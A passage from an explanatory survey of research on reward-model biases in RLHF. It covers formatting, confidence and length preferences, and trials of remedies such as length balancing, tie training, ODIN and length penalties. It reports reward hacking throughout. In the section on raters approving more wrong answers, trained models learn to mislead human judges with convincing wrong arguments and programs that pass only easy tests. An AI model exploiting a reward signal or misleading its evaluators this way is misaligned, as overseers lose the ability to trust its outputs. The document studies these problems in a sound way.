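Singhal and colleagues mostly left the bias in their data unchanged, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) controlled its size in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 such pairs for each format.

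| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest dose in the table was at most about 500 pairs. That was enough for the reward model to learn the cue because only formatting could explain which answer won each pair, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted it. In ordinary ratings, answers with lists both win and lose, and they differ from the competing answers in many other ways. The experiment shows how easily a reward model picks up a cue when no other data contradicts it. I would not conclude from it that one careless rater in a hundred can spoil a dataset.

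As in the earlier tests of reward models, a win rate of 88% doesn't show how strong the preference is. Whether the preference matters depends on how it affects a policy trained with the reward model. Zhang and colleagues first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers by making the winner more probable relative to the loser. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, already used plenty of bold type and lists. After training, it used more of both, even when the reward model had been trained without any added pairs.

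They then compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, starting from a model that used less formatting. In the three-round version, the policy wrote new answers before each round. After the first round it favoured formatting about as much as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and the later rounds strengthened that preference. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also samples new answers during training, had a similar effect. New answers therefore mattered more than the number of prompts, because once the policy writes more lists, there are more lists to reward in the next round.

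Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n selection also exploits these preferences, though it can only pick formatting that the model already produces. The training experiments counted bold type and lists, and many readers like lists, so these results don't show that the answers became worse.

### Stated confidence

For confidence, the evidence from training is more mixed than that from reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence ratings out of 10 to otherwise identical answers. As mentioned earlier, the reward models preferred the higher rating, even for answers that a standard test set marked as the worse of a pair. The researchers also asked four public models multiple-choice questions. The two preference-trained models nearly always rated their confidence near the top of the scale, while their predecessors used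 a wider range.

They then trained their own policies and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. With Llama 3 8B, they made 12 comparisons on six test sets. Ordinary training increased the error in only three. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, the error increased in nine. With Mistral 7B answering directly, ordinary training increased it on five of the six test sets, but always by less than 0.02. The paper's summary, that ordinary training makes calibration worse, is too strong for these results.

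Calibration error can hide a rise in confidence, because it falls when a model gets more questions right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this calculation, Llama's average confidence on one set of common-sense questions was 93% before training (with 72% accuracy), 94% after ordinary training (76%) and almost 100% after training with the confidence prompts (77%). The reward model's preference seems to have had its full effect only when the policy regularly stated its confidence as a number during training.

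Lamparth and colleagues later trained a small Llama model with a newer reward model and found that confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels unless the researchers also penalised length. A policy may therefore exploit a reward model's preference for confidence, but it doesn't always do so. These experiments also measured only confidence stated as a number, and an answer's tone could become more assured without changing that number.

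### Raters who approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available to them. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

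The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model on them. Instead, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests in the collection, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
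| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training, even though Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disapproval.

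Approval had become weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose half of the answers are right and raters approve 75% of those. If they also approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right 62% of the time. If they approve 70.2% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right 52% of the time, barely more often than the 50% for all answers.

The raters' comments and tests help explain what changed. Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant text, and wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, so consistency and passing a few tests were useful cues. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing, while some wrong programs passed every test the raters tried. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed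 58%, but it was easier to read and raters could find the error.

Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

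The experiment's conditions favoured this result. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so raters had to rely on the policy's argument. The paper also lists only the question and the two options as the policy's input, so the policy may never have seen the passage. If so, it could become convincing much more easily than it could become accurate, and its invented evidence is less surprising. Some improvement was possible, though, since training on correctness did raise accuracy. The models were also small and are now old. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes may be harder to catch, and this experiment can't show which effect is larger.

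### Longer answers without human comparisons

Answers can also get longer when training uses no comparisons between answers by raters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. An AI verifier checked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. In the medical run with the stronger of two verifiers, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

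The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Someone writing a rubric about bread can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every false or useless thing an answer might add.

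Adding up points across criteria makes this worse, because easy points can make up for a serious failure, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric gives three points for advising against refrigerating bread and one point each for mentioning crust, crumb, humidity and slicing. The short, correct answer gets three points out of seven, while the long answer gets four for mentioning the other topics, even though it recommends the refrigerator.

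Three leading AI models also compared the medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The instructions for judging without a rubric may have contributed, since the judges had to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

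Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and they trained only one policy per setting. Changing the weights and retraining would better test the cause.

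As with other AI judges, we can't rule out human influence, but the lopsided weights can be explained without hurried raters. Even in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, 76.1% of the weight is on including things.

Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker verifier and 2.8 times with the stronger one, and the loss in overall quality was about twice as large with the weaker one. With the weaker verifier, the policy's HealthBench score also rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments. It went from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 training steps and was back down to 0.277 by step 450, while the training reward continued to climb.

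## Trials of remedies

Removing length from a reward model also tests whether length was a useful signal. The reward model should become less accurate if length carried information about quality, but not if it was only noise.

The test works only if "accuracy" means picking the better answer, but most studies measure agreement with raters' choices. The rater described earlier always picks the longer answer, which is the better one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that scores only length agrees with this rater every time, while one that always recognises the better answer agrees 70% of the time. Replacing the length-only model with the perfect one would therefore lower measured accuracy by 30 percentage points.

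### Changing how raters choose

Some researchers have tried to change the choices people make. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points it collected or by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. A detour for a coin may look good by the first standard but bad by the second.

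Showing people the relevant number for each route, or training them to calculate it, brought their choices significantly closer to the intended standard. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people toward counting points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly moved people toward another.

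The training groups had only ten people each, but one result is relevant to hurried raters. People trained to count points, the easier standard, still did so in a new game, while people trained to judge decisions did not carry that standard over and reported more trouble concentrating. In the original game, people trained to count points followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their choices produced worse behaviour.

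These participants knew the rules of the game, so they could work out which route was better. Raters can be trained to put accuracy before length, but that training doesn't teach them the facts they need to judge accuracy, such as how refrigeration affects bread.

Raters can also score several qualities separately. In HelpSteer, a dataset from 2024, they scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Lamparth and colleagues note that these scores are still correlated, which fits Hosking and colleagues' suspicion that a rater's overall impression of an answer affects the scores for individual qualities. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers and lowered the other two scores. With separate scores, the developer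 has to decide how much each quality counts, which raters otherwise do implicitly.

### Balancing and rewriting the data

Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing, which reduced agreement with held-out choices by 8.9 points on WebGPT, 8.1 on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD. The resulting policy beat the standard one on Stack but lost to it on RLCD, where AI judges preferred it only 44% of the time. Agreement fell by similar amounts on these two datasets even though the policy results differed, so the drop alone doesn't show whether length was noise.

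In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers to detect and reduce length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a six-paragraph answer about bread to a two-sentence one. An AI model condenses the long answer to the length of the short one, keeping its content. If the reward model now prefers the short answer, length probably decided the original comparison. The researchers repeat this with several rewrites and call the pair biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. They then add a training pair that marks the short answer as preferred to the condensed one. They also add pairs that mark an original answer as preferred to a rewrite of the same length with worse content.

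The researchers started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, and classified 47% of them as biased. No person judged the new pairs, so the labels are right only if condensing an answer loses nothing of value and the reward model scores answers well when their lengths match.

The table shows how often one reward model, based on OpenLLaMA-3B, picked the right answer before and after full retraining on these pairs. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

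| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Chatbot Arena pairs where people chose a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The retrained model does no better than guessing on any of these tests. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance, since the average of the first four rows rose slightly. The model no longer makes the mistakes that a preference for length causes, but it also lost the 22 points above chance that it had on ordinary chat, so its earlier accuracy seems to have depended mostly on length.

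The policy trained with it nevertheless did much better. Its length-corrected win rate against a reference model rose from 19% to 37%, and its uncorrected win rate rose from 28% to 33%, while its answers became about half as long. Either the tests didn't measure something the policy learned, or the answers were better simply because they were shorter.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps the original pairs but reweights them to improve a reward model's results on a test of style bias. Lamparth and colleagues report that, as a side effect, accuracy on one easy set of safety questions fell by 44 points. The reweighting gave less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, and the reward model came to favour short refusals of harmless requests.

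### Training on ties

A developer can also add pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and record them as ties. A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so with a score difference of d its loss is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model scores both answers equally. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and to 1.55 when they differ by 3. If the model gives w points for each unit of length and the answers differ by x units, their scores differ by wx, and for small differences the loss is about 0.69 + w²x²/8. Each tie therefore penalizes the weight on length, and doubling the gap in length roughly quadruples the penalty.

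A tie between answers of different lengths marks length as irrelevant, whereas the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues taught reward models that the added feature was bad. Ties could also help distinguish Ana from Ben, who made identical choices although only Ben valued length. If Ana had time to check two equally correct answers of different lengths, she would call them a tie, while Ben would pick the longer one. A hurried Ana would also pick the longer one, so the ties have to come from someone who has checked the answers, or from rewriting one answer at two lengths.

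Moya and colleagues studied this method in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026), for policies trained directly on pairs with DPO. According to a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), they traced a policy's reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of the data: winning answers have more of the feature on average, and the feature correlates with quality. Adding ties reduced this reliance overall. The follow-up selects the ties that should reduce it most within a limited training budget.

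The harm from adding ties depends on whether the reward model can detect quality. Suppose that it can't, that the answers in each pair differ in length by one standard deviation, and that raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time. The best weight for length is then 0.85. Adding one tie for every choice lowers the longer answer's average win rate to 60% and the best weight to 0.41, but only by diluting the raters' choices. If the model can detect quality, differences in quality can account for the choices and their absence for the ties, so length loses its weight with little harm.

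### Two heads and a probe

Lichang Chen and colleagues' ODIN (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns its internal representation of an answer into one score. ODIN has two output layers, called heads, which produce a quality score Q and a length score L. During training their sum has to predict the raters' choices, while extra terms push them apart:

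loss = −log σ((Q + L of the winner) − (Q + L of the loser)) + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length).

The loss falls when head L's scores correlate strongly with answer length and head Q's scores don't correlate with it. These correlations are computed on each batch of training answers. Another term discourages the heads from using the same internal features. If raters chose an answer for its length, L can account for the choice, so Q doesn't have to. The developer then discards L and trains the policy on Q alone.

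This assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated. If they correlate at 0.3, even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would have to subtract the part of its score that length predicts. By the formula for a single cue, the remaining score would rank 10% of pairs wrongly, or 17% at a correlation of 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues report that ODIN largely kept its agreement with raters, and that policies trained with it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same length. Later trials were less favourable. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model, the policy's length-corrected win rate fell from 17% before reinforcement learning to 12% afterwards, so their version may simply have failed to train.

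Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect long and short answers to the same prompts, average the model's internal representations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v that roughly represents length. For a new answer with representation h, they remove the part that lies along v,

h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v scaled to length 1,

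and compute the score from h′.

Lamparth and colleagues compared this probe with a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts it from the scores. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The table shows averages over the five models, using the absolute values of the correlations.

| | No correction | Curve | Probe |
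| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and score, all prompts together | 0.32 | 0.04 | – |
| Length and score, answers to one prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct mathematics answers chosen | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve nearly removed the correlation between length and score across all prompts, but slightly increased it among answers to the same prompt. The two correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher scores. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across prompts doesn't affect which answer it selects.

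Selection with the probe modestly beat selection without it for four of the five reward models on general requests, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. It lost for the AllenAI model, which had slightly favoured shorter answers to begin with, with a win rate of 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers, so the probe still needs a comparison by people who didn't develop it.

### When people want the longer answer

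In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested length balancing and ODIN's two heads on prompts where raters favour the longer answer because the request calls for detail. Both methods reduced the correlation between length and score, as Lamparth and colleagues report. They also lowered overall agreement with raters and more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts.

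With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained after balancing won 25% of comparisons against the uncorrected one and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so balancing had shortened answers instead of just keeping them from growing. The ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, but its answers were shorter than the uncorrected policy's, and ODIN's developers had claimed an advantage only at equal length.

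Bu and colleagues' own method keeps both heads and learns from the prompt how much the length score should count. Length can then count for more when the prompt asks for a full explanation than when it asks for one line. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens against 261. This was a single run judged by an AI model, but the result is what we'd expect if length is a better sign of quality for some kinds of request than for others. In that case, removing length everywhere also discards it where it was useful.

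### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the features alone and reduce the influence of choices that look biased. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that choice is then

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. (This β describes the rater and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The chance of the recorded choice becomes σ(β × score difference), so a choice with β near zero says almost nothing about the scores.

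With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three raters chose the biased answer (D = 0.8) and one chose the sound answer (D = 0.2), and the scores start out equal, the single sound choice has almost seven times as much influence on the scores as the other three combined. Because D depends on which answer the rater chose, a rater who resists a tempting mistake keeps nearly full influence.

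The main trial used about 29,000 test cases built around known biases, such as continuing a failing project because of what it has already cost. Each case had a sound answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the raters, usually by marking the biased answer as better three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and a policy and counted how often the policy gave the sound answer.

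| Biased choices for each sound one | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with fixed weights nearly eliminated sound answers when three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the sound answer.

The method can't correct a bias that the judge doesn't recognise. For the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, adjusted weights improved the policy by over 80 points compared with fixed ones. For the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some kinds its verdicts were wrong more often than right.

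When every pair contains one sound and one biased answer, identifying the biased answer also identifies the right one, so a judge that can do this could label the pairs itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, which doesn't show whether the raters' choices added anything to the judge's verdicts. They also didn't test length or tone. An AI judge would need information about refrigerators to spot the mistake about bread, and a judge that itself favors long answers would not correct the raters' preference for them.

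### A length penalty with a side effect

The simplest remedy is to charge the policy for every word. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt (four in this case) and rewards each one relative to the group. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. Afterwards they tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on 1,000 open-ended trivia questions, for which the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

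| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the heavier penalty also made the policy get far more trivia questions wrong while sounding slightly surer. Its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. A right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time without the penalty, but only 65% of the time with λ at 8. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problems and judged the penalty a success. Agreement with users who challenged an answer showed no clear trend.

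Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one feature redirects the policy toward others that the reward model also favours. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so both push the policy to hedge less.

The results support part of this account better than the rest. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't check whether confident answers earned more reward during training, so the penalty may have damaged the policy's recall of facts in some other way. The loss of accuracy also varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the heavier penalty. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of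 training prompts.

Some independent evidence suggests that a length penalty leaves other faults in place. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty to three other models and found that answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was that the models refused too often. The paper shows this with examples but doesn't compare the number of refusals with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

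### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the shift

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The outcome of training depends on how features correlate in the starting model's own answers, which may not resemble those in the collection.

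A simplified version of their argument uses invented numbers. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of quality and one for each standard deviation of length, and the developer removes the points for length. Each standard deviation of length lowers an answer's value to the reader by 0.1, and confidence has no value in itself. All features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. Rewarding length then shifts the average of any other feature by its correlation with length, according to the formula for the best policy, and removing that reward undoes the shift.

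| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in true value | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The same correction improves answers in the top row and harms them in the bottom row. In the middle rows it also makes them more confident, because this starting model's longer answers were the hesitant ones. A developer testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers would get identical results in all four cases, since neither the reward model nor the collection has changed. Adding more kinds of answers wouldn't help, so the developer has to look at what the trained policy writes.

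A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test still partly predicts how well policies optimised against it will perform. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. The reward models' test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to justify using fixed tests to discard poor reward models, but not to certify that a correction worked.

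### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases. Five lowered the quality of the policy's answers in at least one setting, though for two of these, the curve and the probe, the evidence comes from the reviewers' own comparison. Twelve improved quality by some measure, but their evaluations didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. For the other 13, the published results don't isolate the method's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the evaluations of the 30 methods measured how confident the resulting answers were.

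The methods haven't necessarily failed, since a developer might reasonably accept slightly more confident answers in exchange for better ones. The review's standard for complete success is also very strict, because it requires that no other irrelevant feature change, and nobody can measure every feature. But the lack of confidence measurements is a serious gap, because a length penalty is likely to affect how much answers hedge, and readers use confidence to decide what to believe.

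The review recommends using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers. Developers should repeat this with at least two unrelated starting models. They should also report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction. Shrinking all the scores has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty, so a policy could seem less biased only because it changed less from its starting model.

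If a correction makes answers worse, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying it at partial strength. If some intermediate strength improves on the original, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, it was removing information that the policy needed. This check is worth running even when the full correction helps. In the earlier example of training on length alone, with the KL weight at 1/8, removing the reward for length would only undo the loss, while keeping three eighths of that reward would give the largest possible gain.
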